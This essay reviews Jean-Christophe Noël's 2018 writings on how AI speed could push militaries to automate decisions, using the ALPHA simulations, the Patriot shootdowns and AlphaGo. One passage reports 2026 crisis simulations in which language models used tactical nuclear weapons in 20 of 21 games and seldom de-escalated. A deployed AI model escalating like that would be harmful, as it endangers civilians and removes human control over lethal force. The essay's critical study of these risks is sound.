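# Jean-Christophe Noël on autonomy, machine speed and human command in war

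## Who Noël is and the terms of his argument

Jean-Christophe Noël is a retired colonel of the French air force who writes about air power and military technology. Between October and December 2018 he published three texts on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect war and, above all, the people who command in it. Officers watch a battlefield, work out what is happening, choose a course and give orders. This takes time, and Noël asked what becomes of the officers once machines can do some or all of it faster. He answered in stages, starting with software that sorts drone footage and ending with a machine that acts as the chief strategist, which is a long way off and may never exist.

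Noël began as a fighter pilot. He then held staff posts in which he worked on doctrine (the agreed principles on which forces fight) and long-range foresight, according to the profile page *Jean-Christophe Noël* from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), an independent research centre in Paris. From 2006 to 2009 he was deputy head of the private office of the air force's chief of staff, and in 2009 he was a military fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. He worked at the French foreign ministry's policy planning centre from 2012 to 2017, and by October 2018 he was an associate research fellow at Ifri. He takes his technical facts about AI mostly from press reports, think-tank papers and popular books, and reports no experiments of his own.

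Noël's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), the longest of the three texts, is a study of nearly eighty pages that Ifri published in October. Its subtitle is a question about whether a new military revolution was coming. Much of the study reports the views of American, Chinese and Russian officers and analysts, and Noël does not always say whether he agrees. His six-page editorial of 5 November, *Comment l'intelligence artificielle va transformer la guerre* (2018), condenses the argument and ranks three ways of automating weapons by how much they leave to the machine. A loyal wingman is a robot that stays near a crewed vehicle and does only what its leader orders. In flocking, one person directs a group of robots and may delegate tasks to them, including firing. In the model he calls "Terminator", an AI plans and carries out the whole task. The third text, *L'Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle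 l'art de la guerre ?* (2018), appeared in the journal *Politique étrangère* in December. It organises the material as a forecast and adds definitions of military change that the October study lacks.

### Weak and strong AI

Noël found no agreed definition of AI, so he built one from other people's. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had described the aim as getting machines to do what we usually attribute to animals and humans. Noël liked the brevity but worried that this definition makes person and machine look interchangeable. Cédric Villani, who led a French government report on AI in 2018, had called it a programme for understanding human cognition and reproducing it, which led Noël to caution that we must keep distinguishing what exists from what may exist someday. In the October study, Noël defines AI as a set of techniques for arranging matter so that it handles cognitive tasks effectively,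 by processes that do not necessarily derive from human experience. The last part matters for the rest of his argument, because if a machine need not reason as officers do, its advice can be right and still look absurd to them.

Noël uses "weak AI" to mean systems that solve specific, limited problems; such systems already existed in 2018. Strong AI, which he called only a promise, would be able to do all the tasks that humans do. He placed superintelligence, which would outdo people in every area, beyond strong AI.

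Noël uses the word "strong" slightly inconsistently. In the November editorial he describes strong AI as a machine that can understand complex problems and then solve them entirely on its own, which is less than doing everything a human does. He also writes of AI *becoming* strong, as if strength came by degrees. This looser usage is probably more useful, because the strict pair of terms has no name for a system that handles a wide range of work but still falls short of people in some of it. Much of what he forecasts for strong AI, such as advice on strategy, seems to need only such a system.

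Noël follows the American political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI, whatever its strength, to electricity or the combustion engine, inventions that improved many other things. He does not consider it a weapon. He therefore expects no single new machine to dominate the battlefield, and looks instead at how armies plan, organise and decide.

### The decision loop

Noël borrows his model of decision-making from another airman, the American John Boyd, who broke air combat down into the four steps of the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. As Noël explains it, the pilot watches the enemy aircraft move, works towards the best position, makes the final decision and fires. Boyd extended the model to any organisation with a task to carry out. The side that completes the loop sooner can react to events first and, in a sense, enter the enemy's decision cycle, while the enemy is still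 responding to a situation that has already changed.

This account of Boyd is thin. Henrotin (2019), in *La pensée stratégique de John Boyd*, points out that people often reduce Boyd's work to the loop, though its contribution to strategic thought is much broader. In Noël's dogfight example, "orient" means manoeuvring into position. It cannot mean that for a headquarters, where it has to mean something like making sense of reports, and Noël uses it that way once he turns to AI.

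Even this simplified version of the loop lets Noël identify which steps a machine takes over. Weak AI speeds up observing and orienting by sorting and interpreting data. If software can also direct automated weapons, the machine takes over deciding and acting as well, and this is roughly the point at which he sees more than a change in tactics.

A human in the loop makes each decision, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. One weapon can cover much of that range, as Noël shows with Aegis, the air-defence system that the US Navy introduced in the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, the operators rely on the system's help but decide when to fire and at what. In "automatic special" mode, they set the priorities, such as missiles before bombers, and the system acts by itself. In automatic mode, it works alone but still sends data up to keep the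 decision-makers informed. In "casualty" mode, it selects the tasks it rates best for the ship's survival.

Noël uses the labels inconsistently. In October he wrote that the person directing a flock of armed robots is no longer in the loop but on it. In December he recommended the same arrangement because it keeps the human *inside* the loop. "On" is the better word, since the robots may have permission in advance to destroy any hostile craft that enters their zone. He even lets the leader choose to have them fire without reporting, to avoid distracting the leader. A leader who chose that would not really be on the loop either, at least for those shots.

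### Two kinds of revolution

In the December article, Noël distinguishes between two terms that historians and strategists use, "revolution in military affairs" and "military revolution". A revolution in military affairs is a change in tactics in which armies develop new concepts, organisations and equipment around a new technology. A military revolution changes the structure of armies and their way of fighting so much that politics and society change too.

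Noël's example of a revolution in military affairs is the American one of the 1990s. After the United States and its allies crushed Iraq's army in 1991, many experts asked what part information technology had played in the victory. The model that took hold was that a commander who covered the battlefield with sensors and fused their data could see the enemy's whole layout at once, and then outmanoeuvre the enemy or destroy it by fire.

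Noël takes his example of a military revolution from the seventeenth century, when artillery and a renewed infantry forced rulers to found specialised institutions to make cannon and keep soldiers in the field. Only states could afford this, and they became stronger as a result. A faster or deadlier army would therefore not be enough to answer yes to the title question of the October study.

### From sorting data to strong AI

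The forecast in the December article has four stages, though Noël numbers only the last. It starts with software that armies were already using in 2018. The best known was Project Maven, an American program that alerts analysts when a vehicle or person of interest appears in drone video. Analysts were reportedly processing only 15 percent of their intelligence. In the October study, Noël adds that Maven, used against Islamic State from the end of 2017, recognised the people, vehicles or buildings it was searching for in 80 percent of cases. Other programs searched thousands of documents for names and places, or predicted when an engine part would fail.

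In the short and medium term, he expects weak AI to bring a new revolution in military affairs that extends the old one. The 1990s model showed commanders where the enemy's units were at that moment. AI could also take account of the enemy's doctrine, its generals' habits of command and its economic capacity, and compare the current picture with years of earlier ones, so that commanders could anticipate what the enemy will do. The gain should be largest at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, where there are fewer objects and they follow more regular rules. On land, people make interactions more numerous and prediction harder. In October he had judged more cautiously that weak AI would probably not revolutionise war, but would amplify strategic choices that armies had already made, with more weight on the offensive and a faster pace. The two statements are consistent if the revolution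 is limited to tactics.

Noël's own later account of the 1990s model suggests that amplifying it would have mixed results. In *The American origins of the Multi-Domain concept*, he recounts how American forces tested the model in Iraq in 2003 and reached Baghdad in three weeks. Disastrous American governance then fed an uprising and a civil war, and the whole transformation ended up "buried under the Iraqi sands". Better information had helped to win the campaign but was much less useful in the occupation. Weak AI, as he defines it, would not obviously fix that. In the October study, he lists a similar doubt among the sceptics' arguments, that software may help to win battles but will not grasp the politics that gives a victory its value.

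A military revolution could follow if armies widely adopt AI together with automation. Noël thinks it would begin with the loyal wingman, which something else might replace within a generation or two. What comes next may depend on how much people choose to automate. Some want hyperwar, American general John Allen and his co-author Amir Husain's term for war with almost no human decision-making in the loop. Noël groups its varied opponents under the name "military humanism" and presents flocking as a way to partly satisfy them. He says effectiveness in combat will perhaps settle the matter. Either way, armies would need fewer soldiers, and robots would take on the deadliest jobs, such as going first into a heavily defended area. People would come to admire soldiers for using just the right amount of force as well as for facing danger.

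Noël's own definition requires these changes to reach politics and society as well. He cites Machiavelli, who blamed the condottieri, the mercenary captains hired by Italian cities, for blunting the citizens' military spirit, and thought this was one reason the cities collapsed in the wars of the sixteenth century. Noël argues that citizens who hand part of their security to algorithms might likewise stop thinking about war, leave defence institutions largely to themselves, and face a harsh shock if the robots fail. He also does not accept that robots would necessarily keep a country's losses low, since an enemy beaten on the battlefield can strike at civilians or economic interests elsewhere. The comparison is suggestive, but it is only one comparison, and Noël offers little evidence from the countries that were already fighting with drones in 2018.

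Strong AI is the last stage. If it arrives, Noël expects a "mutation" in the relation between humans and war, on the scale of a change of civilisation. He explains this through the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who saw war as the interplay of the people's passions, the government's reason, and the free play of mind with which a general and an army respond to chance. A machine that advised on strategy would reduce the general's role. It would recommend the best course, as a satellite navigator does, and ignoring its advice would have negative consequences. Political reasoning would shape even the smallest military details, and generals would become less and less useful, as soldiers had before them.

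Whether strong AI would change the *nature* of war depends on which part of Clausewitz one takes. Clausewitz also defined war as an act of violence to make an opponent submit to our will, and Noël grants that no technology has ever overturned that. Strong AI would not overturn it either, because in his sketch war continues and only the human warrior disappears. It would change the balance among passion, reason and chance. Noël agrees with Frank Hoffman, a former US Marine and researcher, that violence, human factors and chance will survive the spread of weak AI. Even for strong AI, the picture of force adjusted exactly to political need seems to assume that only one side has the machine. If both sides have it, each faces an opponent that is hard to predict, and much of the uncertainty returns. Noël does not claim that uncertainty would ever disappear completely. He ends the December article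 with the possibility that strong AI or a superintelligence could endanger humanity's survival, and that people would then have to build barriers against extinction, as the nuclear strategists did.

### How firmly he holds the forecast

Noël warns repeatedly that his argument is conjecture. At the end of the October study he says that the developments he describes are hypothetical, and that AI's path is uncertain enough for people to project their fears or hopes onto it. In December he compared observers of his day to a sixteenth-century witness asked what gunpowder would do to war. With some imagination, the witness might have foreseen a firearm for every soldier, ever larger cannon and eventually a destructive power that threatened the human species, but not the technology behind it. Noël is not always so cautious. In October he wrote that AI would "without any doubt" favour the attacker,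 though in December he wrote only that it "could".

His other caution is that AI research had stalled twice before. Interest and public funding fell in the 1970s, when computers were too weak to fulfil promises such as Marvin Minsky's 1968 claim that machines would match human intelligence within thirty years. A second "winter" ran from the late 1980s into the early 1990s, after expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, proved tedious to design and unable to adapt. The neural networks behind the recent advances also developed slowly, taking about fifty years to get from the perceptron, a 1957 machine, to deep learning. Noël therefore urged prudence in judging the pace of progress. No third winter has come in the eight years since, so his warning is now a weaker reason to doubt his later stages than it was when he wrote it.

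His only known statements on AI and command date from 2018. Ifri lists studies of digital power (2019), Israeli cyber capabilities (2020) and air superiority (2025), which may touch on the subject, but no further title on AI. The French air force launched its journal Vortex in June 2021 with an issue titled *Multi-Domain Operations*. Noël, the deputy editor-in-chief, wrote its opening editorial, *Ouverture*, on the journal's purpose, and its article on American concepts. Later issues covered air power and new technologies (2022) and the Chinese air force (2023), and Noël wrote an overview for the 2023 issue.

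## How machine speed shortens decisions and may drive escalation

Noël's worry about command begins with tempo. He never sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to have three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can get through observing and orienting, the first half of the OODA loop, faster than any human staff.
2. People need a minimum time to analyse a situation and choose what to do.
3. The side that completes the loop faster sets the pace of operations.
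4. So an army that wants to keep up will feel pressure to give deciding and acting to machines as well.

The argument depends largely on the second premise. In the October study, Noël writes that analysis and choice always take some "incompressible" time, and longer when the situation is complex or something unexpected happens. Somebody then has to speak or write the orders, and subordinates have to understand them before they act. Software that followed the battle, interpreted it and sent instructions straight to automated weapons would avoid these delays. It also would not get tired or lose concentration.

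An invented example shows why speeding up only half of the loop creates the pressure. Suppose a headquarters takes 60 seconds to observe, 120 to orient, 60 to decide and 30 to act, for a total of 270. If software makes the first two steps 250 times faster, they shrink from 180 seconds to 0.72, and the whole cycle falls to about 91. The headquarters is only about three times as fast as before, because people still decide and act, and those steps now fill 99 percent of the cycle. Speeding up the first two steps further would save less than one more second. If an enemy automates all four steps at the same rate, its cycle takes 1.08 seconds, and it completes about 84 cycles for each one at the headquarters.

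The value of those 84 cycles depends on the third premise. They are very useful if the situation changes every second, but almost useless if the enemy needs an hour to move a battalion. A faster processor also doesn't shorten the time missiles need to fly or aircraft need to turn. The premise is most convincing where an opponent's next move arrives before a person can respond to it. Noël's best examples are probably electronic warfare, cyber operations and defence against hypersonic missiles.

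### The ALPHA simulations

Noël's main evidence comes from air combat. The American company Psibernetix worked with the US Air Force's research laboratory to develop ALPHA, a program that controls groups of uncrewed fighters in a simulator. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes how it works. The program sorts measurements into categories such as "far away" or "very threatening" and applies if-then rules to them. A training program breeds many versions of these rules, tests them in simulated combat, and keeps the best.

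In the mission they analyse, ALPHA flew four red aircraft against two blue ones, all beyond visual range. The airframes performed identically, but only blue had longer-range missiles and the support of a radar aircraft. Red's extra aircraft were meant to make up for this. The human opponent was Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel. Noël calls him a former fighter pilot, though Lee had been an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft, and had also flown in the cockpits of several fighters. When Lee took the controls in October 2015, he scored no kills and ALPHA shot him down every time.

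Noël finds this less surprising given that ALPHA could examine its options and respond 250 times faster than its human opponents. The figure seems to come from a university press release, Reilly's *Beyond video games* (2016), which says that ALPHA could plan and coordinate over 250 times faster than its opponents "could blink", so it does not compare decision times. Ernest and Cohen give 6.5 milliseconds for a full cycle, or under one millisecond without the handling of incoming data. They put average human visual reaction time at 150 to 300 milliseconds, 23 to 46 times as long as the full cycle. A person planning for four aircraft would need far longer than this reaction time, so 250 may well be too low for a whole decision.

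A bigger problem is that the simulations do not isolate the effect of decision speed. ALPHA had twice as many aircraft, and it used them well. In one tactic, an aircraft on one flank fired a missile that did not need to hit. It forced the blue fighters to turn away, cutting off their best escape from two more missiles fired from the other flank. Lee had helped to develop red's tactics, and a slower ALPHA might have beaten him too. However, Reilly reports that ALPHA later beat other experts, and won even when its aircraft were deliberately handicapped in speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

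In both the study and the December article, Noël cautioned that nobody had yet demonstrated this superiority outside a simulator. AI software has since handled real fighters in mock combat. In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16 the previous year. The safety pilots aboard did not have to take over during the dogfights, but officials did not disclose who won. In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range engagements, the kind ALPHA had fought, again with a safety pilot aboard. It is still unclear from these flights whether AI reliably beats good pilots in such combat, and whether quicker reactions would be the reason.

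### Hyperwar, attack and defence

If the pressure to automate led to automation everywhere, the result would be hyperwar, in which Allen and Husain expected almost instantaneous responses. Noël treats their term and "war at the speed of light", a phrase from the Chinese military researcher Wang Weixing, as slogans that experts use to try to popularise their theses. He takes the advantage of speed seriously, but he does not endorse hyperwar.

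Noël himself argues that speed favours the attacker. He imagines a new kind of blitzkrieg that leaves the enemy smothered and passive. Defenders have usually gained time by delaying and manoeuvring, or with fortifications, dispersion and camouflage, and he thinks AI would weaken all of these. Clausewitz's maxim that defence is the stronger form of war might then no longer hold.

Noël's discussion of signal delay, by contrast, suggests an advantage for the defender. He begins with finance, where traders around the world place 7,000 orders in the 350 milliseconds it takes to blink, and firms put their computers close to the exchange's servers to save fractions of a second. Distance had not hampered drone operations by 2018, but it could once automated systems fight each other under the direction of distant AIs, because whichever acts first would have a decisive advantage. Light needs about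 33 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres and back, and ALPHA could complete five cycles in that time. Ernest and Cohen likewise regard millisecond decisions as an obstacle to remote control. An army might therefore put the AI on the weapons themselves and accept looser coordination between them. The army fighting farther from home usually has the longest links, so delay helps a well-equipped defender. Noël recognises the difficulty for forces sent far from home but does not adjust his claim about attack.

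In Ukraine, jamming has given armies another reason to put AI on the weapon itself. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *From Ukraine to Gaza*, explain that AI can let a drone continue its mission after it loses contact with its operator. The war has not obviously favoured attackers. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) describes a war of attrition in which armies gain ground metre by metre, and drones threaten anyone who appears in a strip along the front, which she compares to the no man's land of 1916. There are exceptions. On 13 April 2026, for example, Ukraine's president announced that his army had taken an enemy position with robots and drones alone. But people still fly many of the drones, so the stalemate is only weak evidence about what fuller automation would do.

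Iran is a better case for fast attack. In the American and Israeli campaign of February and March 2026, de Roucy-Rochegonde reports, the attackers used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-video program Noël described, and struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours. They also killed fourteen of the regime's fifteen most senior figures. The strikes averaged one every 48 seconds, but many teams work at once in such a campaign, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. On the first day the attackers also bombed a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged and which faster processing does not correct.

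The campaign fits Noël's expectation that AI does best at sea and in the air. But Iran could not respond in kind, so the campaign is a poor test of what happens when both sides operate at machine speed.

### Where speed can be a mistake

Noël is much more doubtful about speed in wars among civilians. He writes that basing a counterinsurgency strategy on speed can be a grave error, because societies change at a pace unrelated to the speed of electrons, and using information well depends on politics and local constraints as much as on its military value. He reproduces a 2009 diagram of the Afghan insurgency, which General Stanley McChrystal wanted politicians to see, to show the obstacles engineers would face in writing useful algorithms for such a war.

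Gaza seems to bear this out, but it also complicates his second premise, that the time needed for human judgement can't be compressed. Relying on reporting by the magazine +972, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde write that Israeli officers spent just twenty seconds checking each human target suggested by a program called Lavender. They cite an error rate of 10 percent for the system. The officers did shorten the time, but they gave up judgement to do so.

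Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde link the hurry in Gaza to the mood in Israel after the attacks of 7 October 2023 and the pressure to hit back fast and hard. Israel was not racing an enemy with a faster decision loop. Noël's argument that speed removes the human step depends on such a race. Gaza suggests that political impatience, and software that proposes targets faster than people can properly check them, may be enough to remove it.

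### Machines that react to each other

In a race of this kind, the slower side loses. Escalation is a different danger that arises when each side's machines respond to the other's. Noël gives the example of two pricing bots on Amazon that raised the price of a biology book to $23,698,655.93 in 2011. He writes that each bot replied instantaneously to the other.

The biologist Michael Eisen gave the original account in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print, and found fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The seller profnath kept setting its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook, which set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath was slightly undercutting its rival. Eisen's guess, which Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged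 $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* summarises, is that bordeebook did not have the book and would have had to buy a copy to resell.

Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round. The price therefore rises by 27 percent a round and doubles roughly every three rounds. Neither rule depends on what anyone would pay for the book. Any combined multiplier above 1 would make the price grow without limit. If bordeebook's markup had been below about 0.17 percent, the price would have drifted down instead.

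The bots repriced slowly. In the part of Eisen's post that Adweek quotes, profnath repriced "once a day" and bordeebook followed some hours later. The prices fit that pace. Eisen watched the sellers from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), and ten rounds plus one last markup by bordeebook turn the $1.73 million into the final price to within a few dozen dollars. The price rose because two pricing rules reacted to each other and nobody was checking, but somebody could have stopped the climb on any of those ten days. At one round a second, the whole climb would have taken about ten seconds, and nobody would have had time to notice.

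Noël does not think armies are bound to repeat this kind of chaos. In finance, he explains, people fear resonance, in which AIs that use similar data and algorithms react to a shock in the same way, all sell at once and make the crisis worse. He thinks this risk may be smaller in war because each country's experts would design their own algorithms, or at least modify generic ones, for national security reasons.

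This is a fair answer to resonance, but it does not cover cases like the Amazon sellers', where two different rules reinforce each other. If both bots had set their price at 0.9983 times the other's, the price would have fallen. Two air-defence networks built by engineers who have never met could form a similar loop if one raised its alert level whenever the other dispersed its launchers, and the other dispersed its launchers whenever it detected a higher alert. Secrecy would make such a loop harder to foresee. Eisen could work out both sellers' rules from public prices, but neither army could test its software against the other's before a crisis. Programmers can build in limits, and a maximum price would have stopped the sellers' bots. But they have to think of such limits beforehand, and neither bookseller seems to have done so.

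De Roucy-Rochegonde expects the same spiral between two great powers with equally good AI. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had several days to write to each other, hesitate and back down, but their successors might have only minutes or seconds. She argues that speed itself would push towards escalation, since whoever stops to consult a human is at a disadvantage. This extends Noël's argument to whole states, where it is less secure because it assumes that governments would let machines respond for them. She also reports the opposite view, that armies use AI to collect and rank information and never to make the political choice to use force. Even if that stays true, an automated clash at sea could leave leaders reacting to a war that has already started.

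### Prediction and preventive war

Noël also describes a slower way that AI could lead to war. A strong AI might forecast conflicts somewhat as meteorologists forecast the weather, with more precision as the date approaches. He suggests that this could lead governments to favour preventive wars, and compares the algorithms to the "precogs" in Philip K. Dick's *Minority Report*, who foresee crimes so that the police can act first. Governments might send soldiers to a region to prevent a conflict or to coerce one of the parties, though a politician would still have to answer for the decision.

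The suggestion is plausible, but good forecasts could also calm a government by showing that a feared attack is unlikely. Much depends on how leaders treat false alarms, which are common when the predicted event is rare. In an invented case, 10 of 1,000 crises would lead to war. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the rest raises 108 alarms, of which only 9 are correct. A government that attacked on every alarm would start 99 wars that would not otherwise have happened. Sending troops "to prevent" a war also gives the other side's forecasting software something to react to, the same problem as in the Amazon case.

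### Language models in simulated crises

Crisis simulations published in February 2026 offer some evidence of how AI systems behave when they make the decisions. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whose 2018 book Noël cites on attack and defence, put three leading language models through a tournament of 21 simulated nuclear crises, de Roucy-Rochegonde reports. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games and made strategic nuclear threats in 16. After an enemy strike, they tried to de-escalate only 18 percent of the time. Payne notes that they treated nuclear weapons as an instrument like any other, without regard to a moral threshold.

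Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample, and a game about a nuclear crisis may encourage nuclear moves. Finding out whether the models are more dangerous than officers would require people to play the same game under the same conditions. The percentages also measure what the models chose, not how quickly they chose it. They are still relevant to Noël's fourth step, because an army that automates decisions to save time also takes on the software's tendencies. If the software rarely backs down, speed adds to the danger by leaving people less time to step in.

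## When commanders should trust an algorithm's recommendation

An officer who receives a machine's recommendation must follow it or refuse it. In the November editorial, Noël argues that the officer will bear moral and perhaps legal responsibility either way, but cannot check the machine's reasoning in the time available. Specialists may be able to reconstruct it later from the calculations, but too late for an urgent decision. In the October study, Noël adds that even correct advice can do harm if it is surprising and has to be applied quickly, because people doubt it, ask questions and lose time.

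In *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, Alabergère, a retired French general, writes that the commander shares responsibility in principle with the engineer who designed the algorithm, the politician who ordered the weapon and the operator who switched it on. He still expects people to treat the commander as the first and only culprit. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* gives a legal reason to want a person in that position: a court can punish a commander but not a robot.

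A commander can err by accepting bad advice or refusing good advice. Guarding against one error tends to encourage the other, as American forces found in Iraq in 2003.

### Accepting bad advice: the Patriot shootdowns

Noël's main example of over-trust is the Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. He relies partly on *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years.

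Patriot's operators must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. The trouble began with the logic for automatic mode, which a contractor's engineer told Hawley came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and letting a warhead through could have killed millions. Patriot covers lower, busier airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

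That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles come in too fast for people to manage every step. The Army came home convinced that the mode worked, but it had less reason for confidence than it thought. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recalls that a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to an American barracks at Dhahran, where 28 soldiers died. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. After the war, Hawley writes, the Army cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews.

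On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery's identification signal got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without any warning to the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked the wider picture of air traffic. They were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal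 reported. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both men in the Tornado.

Noël writes that the machine gave the order to fire by itself once the target met its criteria, and that no operator intervened, but the inquiry found that the crew launched the missile. His source, an article in Breaking Defense, also differs from his account, describing batteries in automatic mode that would fire unless a human overrode them. The accounts are compatible if the crew "launched" the missile by letting the computer go ahead, but the inquiry's summary does not give the firing mode. It does call the battery "autonomous", but only in the sense that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Either way, people had a minute to prevent the shot.

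The corrected story is a better example of over-trust than Noël's version. A crew was already involved, so the remedy can't simply be to add a human. The Army had trained that crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But with the computers still in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire, and the first available one did. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic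 missile, and the missile hit the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Noël tells this sequence correctly, except that he blames the operators for missing the spirit of the order. In Hawley's account, the operators carried out the order, and the director either did not know or did not remember what it would set off. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted.

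By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive before controllers can approve a shot, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Within one campaign, the Americans had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly being able to use it.

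### How far expertise helps

Noël concludes that the more an army automates, the more expertise its people need to understand what their choices will set off and to cope when something fails. Hawley agrees, and thinks rote drills made Patriot crews as brittle as the software in unfamiliar situations. He wants crews to train on hard cases and to build trust in the system gradually, separately for each kind of situation. The Army started teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 it was still moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

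Hawley is less hopeful than Noël. He considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Ding places much of the fault years earlier, when contractors design software with little input from the soldiers who will use it. Patriot's automatic mode was almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. A better-trained director might have given a different order, but a launcher that could be ready without firing would have protected the F/A-18 even if the director was badly trained.

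It is harder to say how common over-trust is among officers, because two shootdowns by one weapon are too few to establish a rate. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites studies showing that operators under high pressure often follow algorithmic recommendations without critical review. This is automation bias, and the article predicts that junior leaders will be prone to it. The finding is about operators in general, so to measure the bias in commanders, researchers would need to have officers judge the same realistic cases with and without a machine's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. The twenty-second checks of Lavender's targets in Gaza could reflect automation bias, but they could also reflect haste.

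Better machines may make the problem worse. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how people tend to doubt tools less and rely on them more as the tools become more capable. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) disputes the assumption that a person will catch the machine's mistakes in time, and the Tornado case supports that criticism.

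### Refusing good advice: AlphaGo's strange move

Noël expects that political and military leaders might make the opposite error and reject a winning plan because it looks absurd. His best-known example is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played go against Lee Sedol, whom Noël calls the best player in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move so strange that Lee left the table for fifteen minutes. The chance that a human would have played it was 1 in 10,000. Lee could reasonably have wondered whether the machine had broken down, but the move helped it to win. In chess, a related program, AlphaZero, gave up a bishop for no visible gain, and strong players understood only afterwards that it had taken control of an area from which to attack.

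The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures only how unusual the move was. A broken program would also make moves that no human would play. Both of Noël's examples come from games that the machine won, so they cannot show how often a baffling move is a mistake. They do show that even a great expert cannot reliably identify a bad move by how absurd it seems. This is awkward for the American policy of keeping a human in the loop if, as War Room (2025) argues, that policy rests on a belief in the power of human intuition.

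Go also suits a machine in ways that war does not. Both players see the whole board, and AlphaGo's successor could practise by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Hidden information need not be an obstacle, since a program called Libratus beat excellent poker players over 120,000 hands, but poker, like go, has a fixed goal. Noël admits that programs that excel at chess or go could not play on a board of a different size without reprogramming, and he expects enemies to look for the military equivalent of changing the board. He also recalls that the tsar went on fighting after Napoleon won at Borodino in 1812, whereas in go the rules settle who has won.

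The AlphaGo example therefore shows that correct advice can look wrong to the people best qualified to judge it, but not that odd advice in war is usually correct. The machine's confidence is not a safe guide either. In an experiment that Noël cites, researchers changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.04 percent, and the software then identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent certainty.

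Whether a commander should check a machine's recommendations depends on how good the machine is, how good the commander is, and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are good, and the commander catches six of the ten bad ones but also refuses nine of the good ones. Checking raises the number of errors from 10 to 13. It is still worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does ten times as much harm as refusing a good one, because the total harm falls from 100 units to 49. If the machine improves until 99 in 100 recommendations are good, but the commander is no more skilled than before, the commander will on average accept 0.4 bad recommendations and refuse 9.9 good ones. Checking then raises the total harm from 10 units to about 14.

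This officer is six times as likely to refuse a bad recommendation as a good one. The check is worthwhile only if that ratio exceeds the number of good recommendations per bad one, divided by how many times worse it is to accept a bad one than to refuse a good one. That threshold is 0.9 with the first machine and 9.9 with the second, so the officer's check is worthwhile only with the first. This also supports Noël's rule about expertise, because the better the machine is, the more discerning its supervisor has to be. Where accepting a bad recommendation would be catastrophic, as with a nuclear strike, even a clumsy check is worth having. The calculation assumes that the officer has an acceptable alternative, which a crew facing a real missile may not have.

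### The coalition and the diversion

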